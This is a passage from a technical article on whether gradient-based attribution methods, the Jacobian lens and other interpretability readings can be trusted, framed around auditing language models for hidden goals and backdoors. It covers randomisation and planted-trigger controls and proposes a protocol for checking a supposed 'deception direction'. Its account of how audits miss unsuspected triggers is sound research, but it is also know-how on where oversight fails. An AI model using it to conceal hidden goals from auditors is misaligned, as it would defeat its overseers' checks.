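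For the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt". They trained a new network until it got more than 95% of these labels right, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If explanations for a set of CT scans stayed the same after the diagnoses were shuffled, they could not be about the link between scan and diagnosis.

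The weight test gave these results:

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed |
| GradCAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by their gradients | Map changed |
| Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM, the product of GradCAM and guided backpropagation | Almost no change |
| Gradient times input, and integrated gradients | Signs changed, outline stayed |

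The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the signs of the scores are counted. In a large photograph classifier, the correlation between signed scores from the trained and randomised networks fell to about zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues had randomised the top layers. But the bird was still recognisable after they had randomised several more blocks of layers, and the rankings were still similar when they ignored the signs. A plot of only the sizes of the scores would therefore look much the same for a trained network and a partly randomised one.

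The label test gave similar results. The gradient's maps changed substantially, but integrated gradients still showed the shape of each handwritten digit, and guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

### Why an outline looks like an explanation

Black pixels score zero under gradient times input, as they do under integrated gradients from a black baseline, so both methods tend to preserve outlines. Here are five pixels with two sets of random gradients:

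| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random gradients A | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0.7 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| Scores A | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Random gradients B | −0.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Scores B | 0 | 0 | −1.1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The signs are opposite, but both sets of scores pick out the two white pixels.

Outlines can also come from the way image networks slide small filters across the picture and apply a ReLU to each result. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a network with one such layer and a three-by-three filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it gave a positive result. That pattern is constant inside an evenly coloured area and changes at an edge, so the gradient will trace edges even when the filter is random.

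Edge detectors, which mark sharp changes in brightness, produce very similar pictures without using a model. The edges in a photograph often belong to the object the network identified, so a viewer who recognises the outline of a bird, for example, mistakes it for the evidence the network used.

### Objections to the tests

A method can pass both tests and still be useless. For example, a program could use the network's weights only to seed a random number generator, then return noise as its heat map. The map would change completely whenever the weights changed, so the program would pass both tests.

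Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that the usual way of scoring the test favours noise. Researchers often compare maps with SSIM, a measure of how alike two images look. One factor in it is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For two identical maps this factor is 1. For two unrelated maps the covariance is 0 and the factor is close to 0, which counts as the best possible result. The plain gradient is itself noisy in deep networks, and that may account for part of its good score.

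Binder and colleagues also compared methods by blurring the highest-scoring patches of an image and measuring how far the network's score for its answer fell. Guided backpropagation did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients, although it had failed the weight test. One reason may be that a network with random top layers still does much of what it did before, so an accurate explanation of it ought to stay similar. In ResNet-34, an image classifier, signals can bypass a layer much as they do in a transformer's residual stream, and randomising one late layer left the 1,000 class logits clearly correlated with their old values.

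The intact lower layers also limit how much can change. If they don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the network respond to it. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose one activation is ten times as large as another and both receive random weights. When the larger one raises the next neuron's input, the smaller one raises it by at least as much only about 3% of the time.

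These arguments explain why a map might change little in the early steps of the test. They explain less well why guided backpropagation's map had still barely changed at the last step, when every layer was random. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute that result to the choice of task. In a picture of one digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a trained network and a random one may give the same map even if the method works.

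They therefore built tasks in which the maps for trained and random networks ought to differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation gave different maps for the trained and random networks on these tasks, and it highlighted the espresso in the paired photographs. The evidence is mostly example pictures, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that the method never depends on the model.

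Despite these objections, the test works as a pass-or-fail check. If a method's output stays the same on tasks where it should change, the method can't explain what the model learned. Binder and colleagues advise against using the similarity scores to rank methods that pass, and Yona and Greenfeld doubt that the check is strict enough to distinguish between current methods.

### Random words as a control

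Highlighted words can look plausible for reasons as poor as those behind a bird's outline. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, test them by asking whether they beat words chosen at random. They keep the top-scoring fifth of a text's tokens, delete the rest, and measure how much of the model's confidence remains:

retention = (score with chosen tokens − score with empty input) / (score with full text − score with empty input)

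In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive. It gives 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 with an empty input, so the retention is 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79. The test is repeated on 50 random sets with the same number of tokens. If the chosen words beat 46 of them, the win rate is 92%. Random choices would average about 50%.

A fair comparison of methods has to keep the same number of words for each. Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that an existing measure doesn't do this, because it uses each word's score as the probability of keeping the word. A method with an average score of 0.6 keeps about 60 words in 100, about twice as many as a method with an average of 0.3, and the extra text alone can improve its result.

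Basu and Chakraborty tested gradient and attention scores on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets, for a total of 56 combinations. The win rate was below 50% in 18 of them, 14 of which used gradients. On a film review like the one above, gradient scores selected "a" and "movie", which did worse than every random set.

A fair reading is that the gradient did no better than a random choice of words in half of its 28 combinations. It would be too strong to conclude that a third of the explanations were misleading, because 16 of the 18 win rates were between 40% and 50%, which Basu and Chakraborty class as random in their own chart. The lowest win rate, 29.5%, came from GPT-2 on a task with three possible answers. In a separate test with three wordings of that task's prompt, GPT-2 got 31% to 34% right, so it was guessing. The gradient's win rate in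 that test ranged from 14.7% to 68.6%.

The result also depends on how the test removes words. Attention's win rate in Llama 3.2 on the same task fell from 86.4% to 42.6% when Basu and Chakraborty replaced the other words with text from unrelated examples instead of deleting them. The gradient's win rate stayed at about 83%, so an auditor who tried only deletion would have trusted both methods.

Comparing the highlighted words with those human readers had marked could not replace the control. In the three models where Basu and Chakraborty checked, the win rate barely correlated with how well the two sets of words matched.

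Other interpretability methods can also give misleading results on random networks. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained such autoencoders on ordinary and randomised versions of the Pythia models. Another language model then described each feature and used the description to predict where it would be active. In many settings, the predictions were about as good for random transformers as for trained ones. But the features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens, while those in trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

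### Planting a shortcut

A random control can reveal that a method is finding nothing, but to check that it finds the right thing, researchers need to know the answer in advance. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, arranged this by teaching text classifiers a rule:

1. Invent two tokens, #0 and #1, and let them decide the label.
2. Insert them into copies of real texts, label the copies by the rule, and mix them with the originals.
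3. Train one model on the mixture and another on the originals alone.
4. Give both models new texts containing the tokens. The model trained on the mixture should be right almost every time and the other only half the time.
5. Count how many of the planted tokens each attribution method puts at the top of its ranking.

Step 4 checks whether the model relies on the planted tokens, and in the experiments it did. The experiments also included two harder rules. In one, a token counted only if another token was present, and in the other, the order of #0 and #1 decided the label. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for short film reviews. BERT is a transformer, and the LSTM is an older design that reads a text word by word.

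| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: with context | BERT: order | LSTM: one token | LSTM: with context | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, average of its entries | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients from zeros | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
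| Integrated gradients from a mask token (BERT) or unknown-word token (LSTM) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

The best method for BERT was mediocre for the LSTM on the harder rules, and the reverse was true of gradient times input. Each token has a vector of gradients, and reducing it to one score the wrong way could also ruin a good method. The vector (3, −3, 1, −1) has a length of about 4.5 but an average of 0, because its entries cancel. For BERT, the choice between length and average alone made the difference between finding nearly every planted token and missing more than half of them.

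### Finding the decisive example

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) ran a planted-answer test on larger models that learn a rule from examples in the prompt. Most of the examples fit two rules. If two letters become four, for instance, the rule could be "add two" or "double". One example, in which three letters become five, fits only "add two". The researchers added up the attribution scores within each example and checked whether this one had the highest total.

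The experiments used six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned to do the tasks, and counted only correct answers. Removing one example at a time worked best overall. Among the gradient methods, the plain size of the gradient usually did best and integrated gradients did worst. On three tasks, no method did well.

The gradient methods tended to do worse on the larger models. Asking a model directly which example had been most informative tended to work better on the larger ones, but less well when the prompt contained 50 or 100 examples instead of 10. The gradient methods still worked well on the longer prompts. Six models are too few to predict whether the trend continues in much larger ones, but the results show that a method validated on a small model needs to be tested again on a large one.

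Even removing examples often failed to identify the decisive one. In one task, the model had to choose either the letter in a fixed position or the odd one out. Without the decisive example, Gemma 2 2B still got 98% of the questions right when the fixed position was correct, but only 0.5% when the odd one out was. It chose the fixed position by default, so the decisive example made almost no difference on about half the questions. Removal ranked that example first 56% of the time, compared with 92% on the adding-or-doubling task, where the default was weaker. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be errors in the planted answer, which assumed that the model needed the example.

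### A signal nobody suspected

*Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied people who, unlike the researchers in the tests above, did not know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on a planted signal, such as a striped pattern, a blurred background or a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of younger children. They counted a model as flawed if adding the signal to other images made the model switch to the associated class more than 85% of the time.

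On X-rays that contained the tag, the heat maps highlighted it. But maps from normal models, which ignored the tag, often highlighted it too. Someone who already suspected that a model relied on the tag could therefore have wrongly concluded that a normal model did. None of the methods reliably revealed a model's dependence on the blurred background.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1, "definitely not", to 5, "definitely". The researchers warned some participants about possible planted signals and left the others uninformed. These are the median ratings for flawed models:

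| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient heat maps, averaged over noisy copies of the image | 3 | 3 |
| The training images that most influenced the answer | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but the only people who clearly rejected the flawed models were those who had both a warning and the concept scores. Concept scores require someone to name the concept first.

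Adebayo and colleagues also offered weaker evidence, from the maps themselves, that images without the signal too rarely reveal the flaw. In the experiments with the tag, maps from flawed and normal models had similarity scores of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four gradient methods, which is mostly weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. So the maps did differ, but a person looking at one would not know what the difference meant.

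Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) showed in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that a computer could use such differences. For each planted signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal networks on simple pictures of shapes, then trained a classifier to use the networks' explanations to tell the two kinds apart. On networks it had never seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time from a single heat map, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to between 59% and 69% when the picture had no planted signal and came from a class unconnected with that signal. The classifier also needed 140 networks already known to be flawed or normal, and the flawed ones all had the same planted flaw.

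An auditor looking for a hidden goal is like the participants who had no warning. The prompts may not contain whatever triggers the goal, just as an ordinary X-ray contains no tag, and nobody knows which concept to test. A method's success at finding a goal its users already suspect is weak evidence that it would find one they don't suspect. The false alarms are another risk, because an auditor who suspects a particular phrase may find it highlighted in a model that ignores it.

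Cardozo and colleagues' approach would require many models with known hidden goals. Researchers can train such models, called model organisms, but a classifier might learn to recognise the training that planted the goal rather than the goal itself.

### A control protocol

Suppose an auditor compares a model's activations on 100 prompts, some labelled deceptive and some honest, and finds a direction with a large gradient score that seems to represent deception. Four controls can test that result.

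The auditor repeats the analysis on a copy of the model with random weights. Heap and colleagues gave each random matrix the same mean and variance as the trained matrix it replaced, which keeps the activations at a more realistic scale. The auditor should compare the two models' signed scores and check that randomizing the weights changed the model's outputs.

**Random directions.** In a residual stream with 4,000 entries, a direction chosen uniformly at random accounts on average for 1/4,000 of an activation's squared length. Removing it usually does almost nothing, so it is too weak a control. A fairer control uses differences between the activations on unrelated texts, scaled so that removing each one changes the activation by the same amount. If removing the deception direction has a larger effect than removing any of 99 such controls, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 100.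 If the auditor picked the deception direction as the best of many candidates, each control must also be the best of equally many.

**Shuffled labels.** Retraining a large model on shuffled data is rarely practical, but the auditor can shuffle the labels on the 100 prompts and search for a direction again, as in the random-label control for probes. The auditor then has to compare the two directions on prompts left out of both searches, because some direction with 4,000 entries will almost always fit 100 prompts perfectly, even with shuffled labels.

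In a planted-answer test, a colleague trains several copies of the model, gives some of them a hidden behaviour, and confirms that those copies show it. The auditor then examines all the copies without knowing which ones have the behaviour or what it is.

| Control | Outcome | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The result barely changes | It comes from the text or the model's architecture, unless the task gives a random model the same answer |
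| Random weights | The result disappears | It depends on the trained weights, but may still be wrong |
| Random directions | Many do as well | Nothing distinguishes the chosen direction |
| Random directions | Almost none do as well | The direction has an unusual effect on this output, but its meaning is still open |
| Shuffled labels | New prompts separate equally well | The search would have found a "deception direction" under any labelling |
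| Shuffled labels | Only the true labels carry over to new prompts | The direction tracks something that goes with the labels, perhaps only the topic |
| Planted answer | The auditor misses it | A clean result on the real model means little |
| Planted answer | The auditor also flags unmodified copies | A positive result on the real model means little |
| Planted answer | The auditor finds it and clears the unmodified copies | The method can find this kind of behaviour in this kind of model |

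Random directions and shuffled labels require only extra runs of the model, so an auditor with little time can start there. Planting a behaviour requires training the model and involving a second person, but it is the only one of the four controls that measures how often the auditor would miss something.

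## Why models that behave alike can have different gradients

Randomising a network's weights changes its behaviour, so its gradients should change too. But two networks can give the same answers and still have very different gradients, and some of the differences come only from arbitrary choices about how a network stores its numbers. A few small changes to a model show which scores depend on those choices.

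### Adding the same amount to every logit

A language model or classifier uses softmax to turn its logits f into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so every probability stays the same on every input. But the gradient of logit i changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and g can be any differentiable function. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that the gradient of a single logit is meaningless on its own.

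Take a model with logits 2x and x, and add −2x to both:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First logit | 2x | 0 |
| Second logit | x | −x |
| Probability of the first answer | 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) | 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) |
| Gradient of the first logit | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient of the first logit minus the second | 1 | 1 |

Someone who looked only at the first logit would conclude that x matters to the first answer in model A but not in model B. This kind of difference is easy to create in a language model. If h is the last residual-stream vector, adding the same vector v to each token's row of the final matrix adds v · h to every logit, and no user would notice.

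A term g added equally to every logit cancels in the difference between two logits. It also cancels in the log probability, but the log probability saturates when the model is confident. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two rounds of training could produce models with the same outputs and probability gradients but very different logit gradients.

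Tan and colleagues used the logit difference to compare each wrong token with its correct alternative. They kept only pairs more than 1 logit apart, partly because running a model at lower numerical precision can shift logits by about 0.5. The resulting attributions were informative for some failures but not others.

### An input that never varies

Suppose a model computes f = x₁, and x₂ is 0 throughout the data. The model f = x₁ + cx₂ gives the same outputs on that data for any c, but its gradient with respect to x₂ is c. If c = 1,000, the gradient makes x₂ look far more important than x₁. Corner pixels in images of handwritten digits are like x₂ because they are almost always black.

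Unlike models A and B, these models do differ, because their outputs differ by c when x₂ is set to 1. The gradient correctly measures a sensitivity that cannot be observed in the data. Gradient times input and attribution patching between two inputs from the data both give x₂ a score of 0, whatever c is.

Gradient-times-input scores also fail if x₂ varies but always equals x₁. The model f = (1 − c)x₁ + cx₂ then outputs x₁ for any c. At (3, 3), the scores are 3 − 3c and 3c. Their sum is always 3, but each score depends on c. Activations that nearly always rise and fall together come close to this case, so researchers should report their combined score.

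### Rescaling an activation

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes several ways to change a network's weights without changing its outputs. For any ReLU neuron, multiplying the incoming weights by 10 makes the activation ten times larger, and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change. An activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 become 20 and 0.3, and their product is still 6.

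The gradient with respect to the activation has fallen from 3 to 0.3. Since each neuron can have its own scaling factor, rescaling could produce any ranking of neurons by nonzero gradient size. Gradient times activation is still 6. Attribution patching also gives the same result, because the difference between the two activations it compares grows tenfold as the gradient shrinks tenfold.

Adding a constant to an activation and correcting the next bias changes gradient times activation, even though the model's output stays the same. Gradient times input failed in the same way when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixel values. Attribution patching is also unaffected by this change, because it multiplies the gradient by the difference between two activations, and the constant cancels in that difference.

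| Change to the model | What changes | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Add g(x) to every logit | Gradient of one logit | Gradient of a logit difference or log probability |
| Add cx₂, where x₂ is always 0 | Gradient for x₂ | Gradient times input; attribution patching within the data |
| Add c(x₂ − x₁), where the two are always equal | Separate scores for x₁ and x₂ | Their combined score |
| Scale an activation by 10 and its outgoing weights by 1/10 | Gradient for the activation | Gradient times activation; attribution patching |
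| Add a constant to an activation and correct the bias | Gradient times activation | Gradient; attribution patching |

The best first-order score to report is therefore the gradient of a logit difference multiplied by the change in activation between two natural prompts, with strongly correlated activations grouped. Curvature or saturation can still make it wrong, but it doesn't depend on the units in which a model stores an activation.

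### Pixels that would have mattered in another image

People who read a saliency map usually assume that the pixels with the largest gradients are the ones the model relied on. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, devised a test of this assumption called DiffROAR:

1. Train an image classifier and rank each image's pixels by the size of their gradients.
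2. Make two new datasets, one keeping only the top-ranked pixels of each image (say 10%) and the other only the bottom-ranked 10%. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each dataset and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

A random ranking gives an average of zero, and a good one gives a positive number. Shah and colleagues compared ordinary networks with robust ones, which they trained on images altered slightly to cause mistakes:

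| Networks and images | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks, house numbers | Positive | Positive, and clearly higher |
| Small networks, clothing | Near zero for most mask sizes | Positive |
| Larger networks, photographs (two datasets) | Negative when keeping less than 40% of pixels | Mostly positive |

For ordinary photograph classifiers, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest. The original network may still have used the large-gradient pixels, because a new network may learn to use different ones.

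Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which part of each image was informative. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a meaningless pattern of lines. The trained networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the meaningless block almost never changed their predictions. Yet the gradients highlighted both blocks in ordinary networks and only the digit in robust ones.

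Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. When they put the digit at the top of every image, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted only the top block. They also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the task, for an idealised network with one very wide hidden layer.

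Their simplest dataset has ten inputs. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the label, and the rest are 0. Adding up the first five inputs classifies every example correctly, and the gradient is 1 for all five, wherever the signal is. Now replace each of those inputs x with

φ(x) = 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2 ReLU(−x − 0.5)

Since φ(1) = 1, φ(0) = 0 and φ(−1) = −1, the new model gives the same output as the original on every example. But its gradient is 2 for the input that carries the signal and 0 for the others.

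These two functions suggest why robust training helps. Suppose the signal is +1 and an attacker lowers all five inputs by 0.35. The plain sum falls to 0.65 − 4 × 0.35 = −0.75, which gives the wrong label. The second model still gives the right sign, φ(0.65) = 0.3, because φ maps the small changes in the other four inputs to zero. In experiments on this dataset with attacks of this size, the robust network's gradients picked out the one input that carried the signal.

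An auditor who wants to know which input produced this answer should prefer the second model's cleaner gradient. But the leaked gradient is more useful for finding places where a trigger could act, because it is nonzero at all five positions. The second model would respond to a full-sized signal at any of them, but its gradient doesn't show this at the four empty positions.

### Gradients that jump between similar inputs

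Tiny ripples in a function can also make gradients differ. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of adding a small, high-frequency sine wave to a model's loss, the number that training minimises. Adding 0.001 sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its gradient by as much as 10.

ReLU networks have a similar problem, since they consist of many straight-line pieces and the gradient jumps wherever two pieces meet. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) calculates how the problem worsens with depth in untrained networks. The calculation assumes that each input activates half the neurons in a layer and that, for any two inputs, a quarter of the neurons are active on both. A neuron that is active on one input then has an even chance of being active on the other, so each layer halves the correlation between the two gradients. After 24 layers the correlation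 is about one 17-millionth, and the gradients look like white noise.

Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output as transformers do, greatly slow this loss of correlation. With a standard form of normalisation, the correlation falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of layers, to about 0.1 after 100 layers. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training, so their figures are a poor guide to how severe it is in a trained language model.

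The usual repair is to add random noise to the input many times and average the gradients:

smoothed gradient = average of ∇f(x + noise)

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image, after finding that a pixel's gradient could change sharply between two photographs that look identical to a person. Judging by eye, they got the clearest maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels in an unsmoothed map might matter to the network.

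Averaging removes almost all of the sine wave's effect if the noise is much wider than a ripple, but it leaves the other differences in this section unchanged. If the gradient for an unused input is c everywhere, its average is also c. Subtracting 2x from every logit still lowers each smoothed logit gradient by 2.

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, measured how much smoothing increases agreement between networks that differ only in their training images. They trained two image classifiers of the same design on separate sets of 500,000 photographs and compared the 500 highest-scoring pixels from each. Smoothing raised the overlap score from 0.061 to 0.122 (from about 57 shared pixels to about 109), so most of the top pixels still differed.

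More noise also moved the maps further from the original gradient. Ye and Farnia suggest putting fidelity first when debugging a particular model's mistake, and stability first when looking for patterns in the world that any good model should find.

### Why robust training makes gradients more regular

The unused input x₂ also helps explain why robust models have cleaner gradients. The squared length of the gradient of x₁ + cx₂ is 1 + c², so training that penalises long gradients pushes c to 0, without reducing accuracy on the data. When x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the same penalty gives each a gradient of 0.5.

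Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, make a general version of this argument. A classifier needs to respond to some changes that turn one realistic image into another, but not to changes that make an image unrealistic. A penalty on sensitivity should therefore remove responses to unrealistic changes first. In classifiers of small photographs trained with three different methods, they found that increasing the penalty reduced sensitivity to unrealistic changes while sensitivity to realistic ones stayed about the same. With a heavy penalty, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

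A diffusion model, an image generator whose gradients point towards more realistic images, served as a stand-in for an ideal classifier because nobody has one. The tested classifiers' gradients most resembled the diffusion model's at moderate levels of robustness.

An auditor can't use this remedy on a finished model, because retraining it for robustness would produce a different model. There is also reason to doubt that regular gradients always describe the model they came from. Srinivas and Fleuret used gradients from several networks to choose which pixels to remove from images shown to a standard network. They were better able to identify pixels the standard network could do without when they used gradients from two networks trained with extra penalties than when they used its own. Their explanation is that a logit's gradient mostly points towards typical images of a class, so it may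 describe the data more than the network's decision.

### Whether other readings have the same problem

In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas extends the argument from gradients to everything else inside a network. Training rewards a model for its outputs, but interpretability researchers study its internals, and many different internals can produce the same outputs. For example, if an invertible transformation scrambled a layer's activations and the next layer undid it, the model would behave as before. A probe trained on the original activations would fail on the scrambled ones, even though they would contain the same information.

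Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights until its activations on 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The changes didn't alter the label it predicted for any training image.

Descriptions of circuits aren't unique either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that one interpretation can fit many circuits and one circuit can have many interpretations, depending on how much detail the description includes. Researchers have to fix the level of detail before comparing two models' mechanisms. If they were free to choose any level, the comparison would reduce to comparing the models' outputs.

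Researchers who defend these methods reply that training favors some of the possible internals over others. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in activation space, and activation functions such as ReLU make features more likely to line up with individual neurons. Srinivas agrees these observations are important but calls such structure accidental, and would prefer to train models so that their internals are easier to interpret.

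Braun and colleagues offer one reason the structure may not be entirely accidental. Suppose a network multiplies its input, 1, by weights w and then v, with vw = 1. If small random errors with variance s² affect both weights, the output's expected squared error is about s²(v² + w²). If both weights are 1, this is 2s². If they are 10 and 0.1, it is about 100s², fifty times larger, although the two networks produce the same output without the errors.

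For two-layer linear networks, they proved that the solutions most robust to such errors all agree on which inputs have similar activations. Accuracy on new data and robustness to noisy inputs don't guarantee this agreement. In experiments with ReLU networks, rescaled versions also got worse faster than the originals when the weights were noisy. But even the most robust solutions can differ by a rotation, which changes what each neuron does. The result supports comparing patterns across a whole layer more than assigning a meaning to one neuron.

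A reader's comment on Srinivas's post adds that these models agree on nearly all inputs of interest, and that gradients often measure behaviour on inputs nobody cares about. That may reassure someone using a model for ordinary work, but an auditor looking for a backdoor does care about unusual inputs.

Srinivas and Fleuret cite experiments by Heo and colleagues showing that training can alter a model's explanations while its behaviour stays much the same. But an auditor has one particular model to examine, so it matters less that another model could behave the same way with different internals. A probe or direction is useful to the auditor if it predicts what this model does on new prompts and when someone changes its activations. Success on earlier models is a reason to try the same interpretation on this one, but the interpretation still needs to be tested.

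## Reading unspoken words from an averaged Jacobian

The words "fake" and "secretly" in the credit-card case came from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, the lens uses a single matrix, the average of Jacobians from a thousand texts unrelated to the one under study.

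### From an activation to a list of words

After its last layer, a transformer rescales the residual-stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, to get one logit per token. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies these final steps to the vector h at an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

This gives the tokens that would be most likely if the remaining layers added nothing. It works fairly well near the output, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so late vectors resemble the final one. In earlier layers, a concept may lie along a direction that later layers have not yet converted into the one W_U maps to the matching tokens.

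Suppose the residual stream has two entries, and the final matrix takes the first as the score for "cat" and the second as the score for "dog". If the remaining layers swap the entries, a middle vector of (3, 0) makes the model say "dog", but the logit lens puts "cat" first. The Jacobian of the remaining layers contains the swap:

| | rate for entry 1 | rate for entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| final entry 1 | 0 | 1 |
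| final entry 2 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying it by (3, 0) gives (0, 3), which puts "dog" first. The J-lens makes this kind of correction in four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and pick a layer ℓ and a token position t.
2. Compute the Jacobian of the final residual stream at position t′ with respect to the vector at t, for t itself and every later position. Earlier positions don't matter, because information in these models only flows forwards through the text.
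3. Average these Jacobians over all pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The result is the matrix J for that layer.
4. On the text under study, multiply the layer's actual vector by J, apply the usual final steps, and rank the tokens.

In symbols:

J = average over texts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

If the residual stream has 4,000 entries, each text needs 4,000 backward passes, one per entry, so 1,000 texts need 4 million. Each pass covers every layer at once. After that, each reading takes one extra matrix multiplication.

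Apart from a scaling factor common to all tokens, a token's score is the dot product of h with a fixed vector, called its J-lens vector. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes this vector for a token w as JᵀΓu, where u is the row of W_U for w and Γ holds the fixed gains of the final normalisation. Researchers can therefore use the lens as a probe for any token without labelling texts.

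The Jacobians describe the effects of tiny changes, but the fourth step multiplies them by the whole activation. This is gradient times input again, with the gradient averaged over other texts and an implicit baseline of zero. It passes one of the earlier invariance tests, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the ranking. It fails another because adding a constant vector to a layer's activations, and adjusting the later layers to compensate, could change the word list even though the model's outputs and J would stay the same.

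### The logit lens and the tuned lens

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, compares the J-lens with the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens gave "been", "not" and "a" in the lower layers shown, and "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layers 22 to 24. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the logit lens is biased towards certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

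The tuned lens replaces J with a matrix and a constant that researchers train, layer by layer, to match the model's final output. It predicts that output better than the other lenses do, but this is a drawback for finding intermediate steps. One prompt required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out "Mars" before answering "red". The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. On a scale where the output is at layer 100, the logit lens gave meaningless fragments below layer 58 and "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, while the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the trained constant, which is the same for every input.

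In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda, whom Anthropic asked to review the paper, gives a reason for the difference. A trained map picks up anything that tends to accompany a concept by the final layer, while a Jacobian measures what changes when only the concept becomes slightly stronger. Suppose the final value is h + c, where c comes from another token and always equals 2h in ordinary text. A line fitted to predict the final value from h has a slope of 3, but the gradient with respect to h is 1 because it holds c fixed.

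### What averaging keeps and what it cancels

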